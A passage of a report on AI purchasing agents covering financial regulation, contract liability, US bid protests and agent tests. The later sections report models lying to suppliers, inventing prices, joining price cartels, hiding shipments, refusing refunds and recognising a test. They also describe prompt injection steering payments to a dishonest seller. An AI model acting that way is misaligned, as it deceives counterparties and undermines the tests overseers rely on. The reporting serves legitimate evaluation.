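Read strictly, this leaves less room for autonomy than the FCA's position, because most payments are hard to reverse. But the framework is voluntary, so a company can decide that a £600 payment to a known supplier is not high-stakes. Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, consulted separately in late 2025 on AI risk guidelines that cover agents in financial firms.

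US bank supervisors offer less guidance specific to agents. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. They excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they considered the technology new and quickly changing. A bank's use of agents is still supervised. The bank must operate safely and soundly, and joint guidance from 2023 holds it responsible for work it hands to outside suppliers. According to Mills, US sector regulators rely mostly on existing frameworks, while the states add their own laws.

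For a bank that operates in the UK, Singapore and the US, the UK is probably the place to start, because its rules hold a named person responsible for a failure. A file that would satisfy a UK senior manager should contain most of what an examiner in the other two countries would ask for.

### The dispute over "human oversight"

Banks and payment companies object that regulators demand human oversight of agents without defining it. UK Finance (2025), the industry's trade body, told UK regulators that it was unclear how existing principles apply to agents, and listed liability, definitions and human oversight among the gaps. Without a definition, a manager who approves every order, one who reads a weekly sample and one who can press a stop button could all claim to oversee the agent, although the costs of these arrangements differ greatly.

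Others share the complaint. Covington's *UK financial services regulators approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026) reports that a committee of MPs asked for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on what senior managers are accountable for. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports that Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the FCA's October examples do little to clarify its expectations.

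TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some of its members want worked scenarios, while others want new guidance only where there is evidence of a problem. The second group's caution makes sense, because if the FCA defined oversight as approval of each payment, firms would have certainty but lose most of the benefit of an agent.

Regulators reply that existing duties are enough. The FCA does not plan rules specific to AI, but Ropes & Gray, another law firm, warns clients that they will still be supervised. Firms must still produce evidence that their governance works in practice. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) adds that, in the FCA's view, a firm cannot excuse a breach by saying that nobody can explain the system's output. A duty to take reasonable steps also still applies as the technology changes,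 whereas a detailed rule written for the agents of 2024 would already look dated.

Mills largely sides with the regulators but concedes that a firm would probably struggle to show meaningful human control when a person only observes the agent. He also says clearer guidance on reasonable steps could make firms more confident about using autonomous AI. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects such clarification but no change to the regime itself.

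The regulators seem right that the duty exists, and the industry seems right that a firm can't easily tell beforehand whether it has met it. Until that changes, a UK firm could use the list in Article 14 of the AI Act, even though the article doesn't apply to its purchasing, and check that the person in charge understands where the agent tends to fail and can override or stop it. A firm could also copy its peers. Freshfields summarises a draft report in which financial institutions give each agent its own identifier, require human approval before it deals with outside systems, and put controls on its financial transactions. These steps may not satisfy a regulator, but they give a senior manager much more to show than a policy alone.

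### When the company has to honour the order

In law, an *agent* is ordinarily a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can bind them to a contract. Software is not a legal person, so courts treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. A buyer who uses software is therefore bound much as a principal would be. In 2024, when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

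Under US law, two computer programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. This rule predates AI agents. It comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. The order still has to be attributable to the company, for example because it came through the company's own account. Federal law has a similar rule, which also covers New York. English law reaches the same result through general principles, because a company that sets up a system to place orders gives suppliers good reason to think it means to honour them.

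A spending limit binds a supplier only if the supplier knows or should know about it. Suppose a human buyer with authority to spend £5,000 signs an order for £8,000. The company may still have to pay if it gave the supplier reason to believe that the buyer had authority for that amount. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. A court would probably reach the same result for an AI agent, either by analogy or by treating the order as the company's own act. A limit that exists only in the company's settings therefore doesn't cancel an order that gets past it.

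The US model law lets individuals, but not companies, cancel some mistaken transactions. A person who makes an error when dealing with a company's program, such as typing 400 instead of 40, can cancel if the program gave no chance to correct it and the person acts promptly. A company whose program mistakenly orders 400 boxes has to rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely helps a buyer unless the seller knew something was wrong.

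The leading case on mistakes by machines comes from Singapore. In 2017, after a fault on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that Quoine had no right to reverse them. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the program's author knew and intended, since the program could only do what its author had designed it to do.

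That reasoning fits language-model agents poorly, because nobody decides in advance exactly what they will do. A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting includes an optional rule for such cases. A supplier could not rely on an order if the buyer had no reason to expect its system to place it and the supplier knew or should have known this. The rule has no force until a legislature adopts it.

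### Who bears the loss

Once a contract is binding, the company owes the price unless the supplier has broken the contract. How the company pays affects its chances of getting the money back. The table compares a consumer's position with a larger company's.

| What went wrong | Consumer | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger uses the card | Pays at most £35 in the UK, $50 on a US credit card | UK: depends on the contract. US: $50, unless it has ten or more employee cards and agreed to bear more |
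| Card purchase is missing or not as described | Can dispute the payment; in the UK, can also claim from a credit card issuer on items costing from just over £100 to £30,000 | Can dispute the payment under the card network's rules |
| A fraudster tricks the payer into a bank transfer | UK banks usually refund up to £85,000 | No equivalent right in the UK, except for very small businesses |
| A stranger sends a bank transfer | The bank refunds most or all of it if the payer reports it in time | UK: the contract can reduce the refund. US: the company may bear the loss if the bank followed an agreed security procedure |
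| A stablecoin payment goes wrong | No general right to reverse it | No general right to reverse it |

A *stablecoin* is a digital token that its issuer aims to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Transfers are normally final once the network records them, although some issuers can freeze stolen tokens. The 2025 US stablecoin law mainly covers issuers' reserves and their duty to redeem tokens for dollars, not disputes over purchases. This limited recourse is a serious drawback for a company that expects its agent to make mistakes.

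The protections against strangers don't help when the company's own agent makes a bad purchase. The company gave the agent access to the account, so the bank will treat the payment as authorised. If a fraudster takes control of the agent, the company can argue that it did not authorise the payment. But under the US rules on business transfers, it would generally have to prove that the fraudster did not get in through its staff or systems, which would be very difficult when the attack was on its agent.

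Lawmakers give businesses less protection than consumers because they assume businesses can read contracts, negotiate terms, buy insurance and run controls. This is why a consumer in the EU or the UK can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but a company cannot. Similarly, new EU product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but only individuals can claim under them. A company has to rely on its contract with the software vendor, which will often cap damages at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits.

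### A useless order that broke no rule

Suppose one of the laboratories retires a blood analyser on Monday and nobody updates the stock system. On Wednesday the agent detects that the chemicals for that analyser have dropped below their set level, and orders £480 worth. The supplier is on the approved list, the price matches the contract, and the order is under the £500 limit. The laboratory can't use the chemicals, and the supplier won't take them back because they have to stay cold.

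The company has to honour the contract, since the agent acted within its authority. A buyer cannot cancel a contract just because it misjudged what it needed. In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats that he believed were old and received new ones, which were no use to him. The court held that his mistake about the oats did not undo the sale, even if the seller knew of it. To undo it, he would have had to be mistaken about what the seller was promising. The laboratory's case is weaker still, because the supplier did not know that the analyser had gone.

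The chemicals also match their description and would work in the analyser they were made for. If the company paid by card, it has no grounds for a dispute, because the right goods arrived. If it paid by bank transfer, its bank will reply that the company authorised the payment. If it paid in a stablecoin, it can only ask the supplier for a favour. A claim against the agent's vendor would probably fail too, since the agent followed the company's instructions and used the company's own out-of-date stock record.

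So the company loses £480, as it would have if a technician had placed the order. But a technician would probably notice that the analyser was gone. An agent might place the same order again the following month, or place it at ten laboratories that retired the same model, for a loss of £4,800.

The answer changes if the supplier behaved badly. If it had hidden text in its online catalogue to make purchasing agents order more, the company could try to cancel the contract for fraud or misrepresentation. It would need records of what the agent read, and would have to show that the text affected the order. The size of the order may also matter. If the agent had ordered £48,000 worth, a supplier that knew of the £500 limit could not reasonably rely on the order, but one that had never heard of the limit might be able to. The company can easily tell its suppliers in writing what its agent may spend.

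The company can also negotiate before the agent starts buying. A supplier that wants regular orders might agree to let the company cancel within 24 hours, or before the goods leave the warehouse. A vendor might agree to cover purchases that break the limits it promised to enforce, but probably not purchases within those limits. A right to cancel the chemicals order would have helped only if somebody had looked at the order by Thursday.

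## Applying the rules for public money

When a private company's agent picks the wrong supplier, the company loses its own money, and the suppliers it turned down can rarely challenge the choice. Losing bidders for a public contract, however, have a right to equal treatment. For contracts above certain values, they can also demand reasons, challenge the award and hold up the contract while the challenge is decided. A public body therefore has to be able to explain its agent's scores to a losing bidder's lawyers. In the US, it also needs an official with the legal power to commit the money.

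### Who can commit the US government's money

Normally, only a *contracting officer* can sign a contract for the US federal government. Each officer holds a *warrant*, a certificate that names them and states any limits on what they may sign for. Agencies choose these officers for their experience, training, judgement and character, among other things. No rule expressly bars software from holding a warrant, but the criteria were plainly written for people.

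Apparent authority, which can bind a company to an order above its buyer's spending limit, generally doesn't bind the US government. Since *Federal Crop Insurance v. Merrill* (1947), courts have expected anyone who deals with the government to check that the official has the authority to act. A careful supplier would therefore want to see a contracting officer's name on any order sent by a federal agency's AI agent. If the agent sent out an $80,000 order that no contracting officer had approved, the supplier might deliver the goods and not get paid unless an authorised official ratified the order afterwards.

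Federal agencies also may not hand *inherently governmental functions* to contractors. A 1998 law defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. The traditional list in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal buying, includes deciding what the government buys, voting on a panel that selects a supplier, and awarding a contract. The ban concerns contractors, so it doesn't clearly cover software that an agency runs itself. It comes closer to applying when a vendor hosts the agent, writes its instructions and updates its model.

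That list contains an exception that supports the case for autonomy. An agency may let a contractor buy supplies at prices within a set range, subject to other reasonable conditions. If a contractor can buy within limits that officials set beforehand, there seems to be no reason in principle why an AI agent could not. But this argument appears to be untested, and an agency that relied on it would probably become the test case.

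The procedures required for a purchase depend mainly on its value. In October 2025 the threshold for micropurchases, which are exempt from competition, rose from $10,000 to $15,000 for most goods. Simplified procedures apply up to $350,000. GSA also maintains catalogues of pre-negotiated prices. GovWin's *Navigating the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports that the rewritten rules require at least three quotes for catalogue orders above the micropurchase threshold.

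### The missing rule on AI in bid evaluation

The rewrite began in April 2025. Agencies adopted new text through temporary "deviations" from the old rules, and in June 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, began proposing permanent versions. The first four proposals do not cover Part 15, on choosing between competing bids, according to a list from the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government.

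One proposal would make AI mistakes easier to find, though that isn't its purpose. Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) says that a bidder who protests to the buying agency, where independent review is available, would receive a redacted copy of the document that explains the award. If an AI model had invented a flaw in the losing bid, the bidder would be well placed to notice.

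In late October, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported that no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. Industry and legal experts asked the FAR Council to set standards. Standards would help agencies as well as bidders, because officials can't now know in advance whether a court will accept an evaluation that a model helped to draft.

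The government has paid more attention to contractors' use of AI than to its own. On 1 October, GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts, which it can use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026). GSA's June draft of an AI clause would have made contractors disclose the generative AI they use in their work, without requiring GSA to disclose its own. David Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors, objected to the draft in *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026). The Department of Commerce (2026) argues that when bidders disclose their use of AI, officials can see "what is automated, what is human-driven". A losing bidder could reasonably ask for the same information about the evaluators.

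Two OMB memos from 2025 come closest to a rule on agencies' own use of AI. They require civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and to manage the risks of any that are "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Timm has "no doubt" that bid evaluation qualifies. This seems less certain, since no firm has a right to win a contract, though every bidder has a legal right to fair consideration.

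### What US agencies use AI for

Timm found more than 50 uses of generative AI, agents or language processing in procurement or administration in the civilian inventories for 2026. Agencies labelled only one of them high-impact. The Department of Energy lists a tool for checking vendors' compliance, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) describes automated compliance checks and the drafting of procurement documents. A Department of Health and Human Services tool assists reviews and helps to draft technical evaluations, so it probably comes closest to influencing who wins a contract. None of the three agencies describes these tools as having the power to award contracts.

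Timm also cites a June 2026 report in which the VA's inspector general criticised the department for treating AI chat tools like a search engine. The report covered clinical use, so it is weak evidence on how the VA buys things.

The Defense Department is exempt from the memos, but some of its invitations to bid disclose AI use anyway. *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026), from Timm's law firm, Burr & Forman, discusses one from Special Operations Command. Under that notice, AI tools may review the bids, officials make all final judgements, and any "generated report data is not saved." Giving officials the final say is a much weaker safeguard when the reports aren't saved, because if evaluators read an AI report before forming a view, nobody can check afterwards how much of their judgement came from it.

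The legal risk depends on what the software does. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) distinguishes rules-based tools that check whether a bid complies with instructions from generative tools that suggest a bid's strengths and weaknesses. A missing form is easy to verify, but a claim that one bidder has a "superior approach" to staffing requires judgement, and under the FAR that judgement must come from the official who selects the winner.

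Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, writes in *Abdicated Judgment* that an official choosing a contractor may use other people's analysis. The decision must still represent the official's "independent judgment" and include the reasons for any trade-offs. She imagines an official, short of staff and time, who reads a 50-page AI report, spots no errors and adopts it. The file looks thorough, but nobody in the agency can explain why the winner's better technical score was worth the higher price.

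Tillipman accepts that officials have always relied on evaluation teams without reconstructing their every thought, and says courts accept this too. She distinguishes these teams from AI tools because an official can question a human evaluator and ask for a second look, whereas a vendor's licence may prevent the agency from examining how its tool weighed a bid. Officials can also question a model about its scores, but its answer may not describe how it reached them. PubK's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* expresses doubt that a model's written reasoning could replace the official's documented judgement.

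Tillipman would allow the tools but require them to give readable reasons tied to the published criteria and to passages in the bids. Evaluators could question or reject the results. This could improve on some purely human evaluations, since an evaluator who has to link each criticism to a page of the bid is less likely to criticise something the bidder never wrote.

### Challenges that involve AI

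The most prominent US dispute concerns a support contract for White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Army chose Southwest Range Services' $449.4 million bid over TRAX International's $420.0 million bid. Army evaluators had marked TRAX down for proposing to reassign existing staff by mirroring the range's organisational structure. TRAX said its bid mentioned "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded the criticism was a mistake.

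GAO still rejected the protest in *TRAX International Corporation* (14 May 2026). The official who chose the winner had not relied on the mistaken weakness when comparing the bids, and the weakness fell under a less important criterion. GAO's summary of its grounds does not mention AI.

TRAX then sued in the Court of Federal Claims. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026), TRAX calls the mistake a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board checked. It also complains that the Army's records don't show whether people or software identified the winner's strengths. TRAX says the Army did not explain how the mistake arose, according to a report carried by the law firm Tully Rinckey. The case still appears to be open. TRAX has not publicly proved that AI caused the error, and people reading long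 bids also make such mistakes.

GAO's reasoning is useful regardless of who invented the criticism. An award can stand despite an invented criticism if the deciding official wrote a separate comparison that didn't depend on it. If the official had copied the criticism into the reasons for the award, TRAX would have had a much stronger case.

The same decision restates the equal-treatment rule, under which a losing bidder can win a challenge by showing that the agency unreasonably denied it credit for something nearly identical to what earned the winner credit. This is a problem for an agency that scores bids with a language model, because the model may score the same paragraph differently on two runs. The agency could check for this before an award by having the model score the same passages several times, with the bidders' names removed.

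Other challenges have made less progress. Salient CRGT alleged that a Defense Department body had let AI evaluate bids instead of its staff, but GAO treated the claim as abandoned and dismissed it in January 2026. According to Timm, no protest on this issue had reached a decision on the merits as of July. Bidders may struggle to find evidence of AI use, particularly when evaluators use chatbots unofficially. The National Law Review suggests that debriefings, in which an agency explains an award to losing bidders, may give the first sign of it.

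Timm describes one GAO decision that did depend on AI, specifically the winning bidder's. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration paid 15% more for a bidder that planned to use Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date. GAO accepted this even though the published criteria did not mention AI.

An agency can lose a bid protest because of poor records even when no AI was involved. SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency's Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* describes a successful 2026 protest against the Defense Intelligence Agency on those two grounds. PubK expects the first successful protest over AI to be decided on documentation too. That seems likely because missing records are easier to prove than a model's influence.

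A court has also dealt with officials who adopted a model's output, though the *Learned Societies* litigation concerned cancelled humanities grants, not a bid dispute. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* describes staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, as rubber-stamping what a language model produced. It presents the ruling as a warning against treating a model as if it had its own authority.

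Agencies have a practical reason to avoid protests even when they expect to win. A timely protest to GAO usually stops work on the contract. GAO decided every protest in fiscal 2025 within its 100-day limit (GAO, 2025), but an agency that saves two weeks of evaluators' time can still lose three months defending the result.

### How the UK and the EU differ

The UK's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, places duties on the public body and has no equivalent of the warrant. The body decides internally who may sign contracts. The top official in a central government department answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending and delegates authority downwards.

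UK guidance does not ban the use of AI to evaluate bids. The Cabinet Office's procurement note on AI deals mostly with suppliers, and lets buyers ask whether a bidder used AI to write its tender. The government's 2025 AI Playbook covers officials' own use of AI. It calls for meaningful human control at the right stages but leaves departments to work out which stages those are.

The EU's 2014 procurement directive doesn't require a named official either, but national law may. Italy's 2023 procurement code requires a named person to be responsible for each project. It also allows automated decisions if a person can check, confirm or reject them, which is clearer than anything in the FAR.

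The directive has long allowed one kind of automated ranking, the electronic auction. Bidders submit new prices or other measurable values, and software ranks them by a formula that the buyer disclosed beforehand. Any bidder can use the formula to reproduce its own result, which it couldn't do if a language model had assessed its staffing plan. The directive excludes contracts for intellectual work, such as designing a building, from electronic auctions when software can't rank the bids.

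| | US federal government | UK | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commits the money | A contracting officer, or a cardholder for small purchases | The public body, through its own delegations | The public body; national law may name an official |
| Main threshold | Competition generally starts above $15,000 | Full rules start at about £135,000 for central government goods and services | Full rules start at €140,000 for central government goods and most services |
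| Reasons for losing bidders | A debriefing on request in larger competitions | A summary for every bidder whose tender the body assessed | Reasons within 15 days of a request |
| Time to challenge | A timely GAO protest usually stops work | Eight working days before signing | Usually at least 10 days before signing |
| Records | Generally kept for six years after final payment | Enough to explain material decisions, kept for three years | Enough to justify decisions at every stage, kept for three years |

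The European Commission included a revision of the directives in its work programme for 2026, but the 2014 rules apply until a replacement takes effect. The EU AI Act adds little here, since its high-risk list does not include the evaluation of companies' bids.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's Prime Minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) reports that its role was to manage and award all public contracts, which Rama said would make the process "100% free of corruption". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) describes the job as overseeing contracts, which is a much weaker role than awarding them.

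The idea has a reasonable basis, because an official can take a bribe and software can't. But a corrupt supplier could instead pay whoever writes the criteria or controls the system. The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* noted at the time that Diella could be manipulated and that the extent of human oversight was unclear. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person was still accountable for it.

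Later news has mostly been about Diella as a character. DW reports that Diella addressed parliament and appeared at public events, with a script that other people may have written. The actor who supplied its face and voice has gone to court over their use. SamSearch's *Albania Unveils AI-Driven Procurement System to Enhance Public Transparency* describes a plan to fully digitalise the procurement process, from market research to contract monitoring, before 2030. It is hard to find a tender that Diella has decided, so there is no real evidence yet from Albania on whether an AI can award contracts more honestly than officials do.

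### Where an agent has to stop

Suppose a US federal health laboratory needs 40 boxes of pipette tips at $20 each, or $800 in total. An agent can detect the shortage, check whether the rules require a particular source, compare catalogue prices and fill the basket. It is safest for the agent to stop before placing the order, because the power to spend belongs to a named cardholder. Even under the blanket authorisation that GAO accepted for routine card purchases, a person used the card.

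The cardholder could save some time by approving a day's baskets together. An agency might also argue that a cardholder who sets exact limits for an agent has placed the orders through it. No federal rule clearly allows or forbids this. After delivery, someone other than the cardholder should confirm receipt, and an approving official reviews the card statement.

The rules forbid splitting a known need into smaller orders to stay below $15,000. This matters for repeat orders, because an agent that buys $800 of tips every week spends $41,600 a year. If the laboratory can predict the year's demand, a contracting officer should get at least three catalogue quotes, which the agent could collect, and then buy the tips under one larger order.

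A UK department has more freedom with a £600 order because the full procurement rules don't apply at that value. It could let an agent place the order if its own delegations allowed this, but its top official would still have to defend the arrangement to Parliament.

Suppose the US laboratory invites bids for a four-year, $6 million contract to maintain its equipment, and five companies reply. The agent can help at every step, but an official has to take over several times.

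| Step | What the agent can do | What an official has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Research the market and draft the criteria | What to buy, and how much each criterion counts |
| Checking bids | Flag missing forms and late submissions | Whether to exclude a bidder |
| Evaluation | Find the passages relevant to each criterion | Each strength, weakness and rating |
| Choosing | Set out prices and ratings side by side | Whether a better bid is worth its higher price |
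| Award | Prepare the contract and notices | Whether to sign |
| Challenge | Assemble the file | How to defend or correct the decision |

The most important handover to the agent happens during evaluation, well before anyone signs. If the agent proposes the ratings and officials only confirm them, those officials may later sign off on judgements that nobody in the agency made. As a precaution, evaluators could write their own ratings before they see the agent's, then use the agent to look for passages they missed. They would still have to read all five bids, so the agency would save much less time than it hoped.

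## Testing how reliably an agent spends

The laboratory company estimated its savings by assuming that managers would have stopped 40 bad orders a year, each costing £150, but nobody had measured either number. With 80 bad orders at £250 each, the £12,720 gain would become a small loss. The company therefore needs its own figures before it gives an agent authority to spend. Published experiments can help it decide what to measure, but few resemble its purchasing closely enough to predict its results.

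### What to measure

The order of chemicals for a retired blood analyser broke no rule but was still the wrong purchase. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a system for settling such cases. The system separates five questions: whether the agent was allowed to act, what it did, whether that met the need, who caused any failure and what was lost.

| Failure | Example | How to detect it in a test |
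|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | Tips that don't fit, or 400 boxes instead of 40 | Compare the order with a need that the laboratory wrote down beforehand |
| Wrong price | £19 a box when the contract says £15 | Compare with the contract and that day's quotes |
| Wrong supplier | A supplier that is not on the approved list | Compare with the list |
| Breach of a limit | Two £300 orders that avoid a £500 limit | Add up related orders, and count attempts that the system blocked |
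| Failure to report a problem | Paying an invoice without mentioning that the delivery record is missing | Compare the agent's report with the system's logs |
| Yielding to manipulation | Choosing a dearer box because of a seller's claim | Repeat the purchase with and without the claim |

A single success rate hides rare, large losses. Suppose two agents each place 1,000 orders for a company. Agent A gets 980 right, and each of its 20 mistakes costs £20 in return postage, for a total of £400. Agent B gets 999 right, but its one mistake is to pay a forged £13,000 invoice. Agent B has the better success rate but loses the company more than 30 times as much money. The company should therefore record each agent's losses per £1 million spent and its largest single loss, as well as its success rate.

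A short test will usually miss agent B's mistake. If a payment like that happens once in 5,000 orders, a test of 200 orders has about a 4% chance of including one. The number of error-free purchases needed to justify trust depends on the size of the possible loss, but 200 is too few here.

### Claude runs a shop

The best-known experiment with real goods is Project Vend, a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run it for about a month in spring 2025, and Anthropic published the results that June. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and filled the shelves.

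The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to below $800. The model was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, and it refused orders for harmful ones. However, Anthropic reports that it gave discounts to people who pressed for them, passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented. The steepest fall in value came from a batch of metal cubes, which the model bought and then priced below cost without doing any research. It also didn't reliably learn from its mistakes, and was offering discount codes again within days of announcing that it would abolish them.

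In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also opened shops in New York and London and gave the agent better tools, including a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

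Adding a second agent as manager worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. This is discouraging for companies that hope to have one agent approve another's purchases. Companies also have reason to measure all the money an agent gives away, because a rule against discounts can push it towards refunds.

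Both agents remained easy to persuade. They were ready to sign a contract fixing January's price for a large quantity of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Staff also persuaded the shopkeeper that one of them had been elected chief executive.

Project Vend is weak evidence about purchasing without approval, because in the second phase the agent could not access a payment interface and had to ask a person before buying anything. The agent could still lose money through its prices, refunds and credits. Its customers were also unusually determined to trick it, so it might have done better in an ordinary office shop.

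Later versions have gone further. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real boutique in San Francisco, run by an agent built mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. That month Anthropic published Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees and agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Employees whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices and generally didn't notice. A company that only checked whether the right goods had arrived might also miss worse prices.

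### A simulated year of trading

Researchers can run a simulation many times, whereas a real shop gives them only one result. Andon Labs' first Vending-Bench, from early 2025, had models run a simulated vending machine. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, started with $500 and finished with an average net worth of about $2,218 over five runs. In its worst run, it sold nothing and finished with $476. A person who tried the task once finished with $844, well below the model's average but well above its worst run.

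Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. A model again starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, orders from them by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods, and reliable ones can go out of business. The score is the average year-end bank balance over five or six runs.

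Models from 2025 struggled with the dishonest suppliers. Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers" and once paid before receiving an order specification. The best model in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, finished with about $5,478.

A year later the best score has tripled. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' results, gives scores of $16,484 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and $15,515 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The research group Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make far more, about $63,000, though no person has been recorded earning that much.

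Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628. According to 新智元, it recognised that it was in a test and recalled the paper about it. It suspected that customer complaints and a supplier's collapse were part of the test. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of its poor score. A model that recognises a test could equally behave better in it than at work, which would be more dangerous for a company relying on the result.

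The bank balance also doesn't show how the agent made its money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the models behaved in solo runs and in games where they competed. The paper counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
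|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, and kept goods it hadn't been charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

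In one run, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid its previous distributor, reduced them by about a fifth and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged the lower figures. In another, it gave a supplier a list of prices it said it was already paying, but it had asked for those prices elsewhere and been refused. The new supplier matched them.

On a test that scores only money, the second run was a success. But the law generally treats statements by a regulated company's agent as the company's own, so a supplier that lowered its prices because of an invented quote might be able to cancel the contract or claim damages for misrepresentation. The company should therefore also score the agent's honesty towards suppliers.

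An agent can be honest and still trade well. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of any model when Andon Labs published these results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 over six competitive runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. Under the solo test's instructions, only the model's bank balance counts, so a company that gives its buying agent only a savings target might see similar behaviour. TechRepublic recommends putting limits, such as a ban on false claims, in the agent's instructions.

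Changing the model can change all of this. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. A company that switched from Astra to Sol to save money would keep 93% of the score, but its agent would sometimes lie to suppliers.

### When sellers influence the agent

Text written by sellers or third parties can change what an agent buys. Some of it is ordinary advertising, and some is prompt injection.

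Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft studied both in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which 100 customer agents bought meals and home repairs from 300 business agents. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt at manipulation, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models sent all of their payments to the dishonest seller when they were exposed to planted instructions.

Even without an attack, the customer agents tended to accept the first reasonable offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. A company can avoid some of this by collecting all the quotes before the agent sees any of them.

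Allouah and colleagues (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025) tested agents in a mock online shop. They randomly changed each product's position, price, ratings and labels to see how this affected the agents' choices. All the models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. The models avoided products marked as sponsored and favoured those that the shop endorsed. Small changes to a product's description, written to appeal to AI buyers, could greatly increase its share of sales.

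People also favour products at the top of a page, but a company's staff don't all have the same habits. An agent that places 20,000 orders a year has one set of preferences, and a seller who discovers them benefits every time. A filter for hostile instructions wouldn't catch a flattering description, which may be true. A signed mandate can stop the agent from exceeding its price limit, but not from choosing the worse of two products within that limit.

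Both experiments used models that are well out of date, and newer ones are much better at ignoring planted instructions. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) gives Google's result on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, in which attacks through third-party text succeeded 0.0% of the time. The weakest models of 2025 did far worse, though Claude Sonnet 4 also resisted every attack in Microsoft's market. The benchmark covers only planted instructions, so a model that does well on it may still prefer the top row or a well-written description. A company also has to test the model it will use, which may be a cheaper one.

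### Keeping to the task and reporting problems

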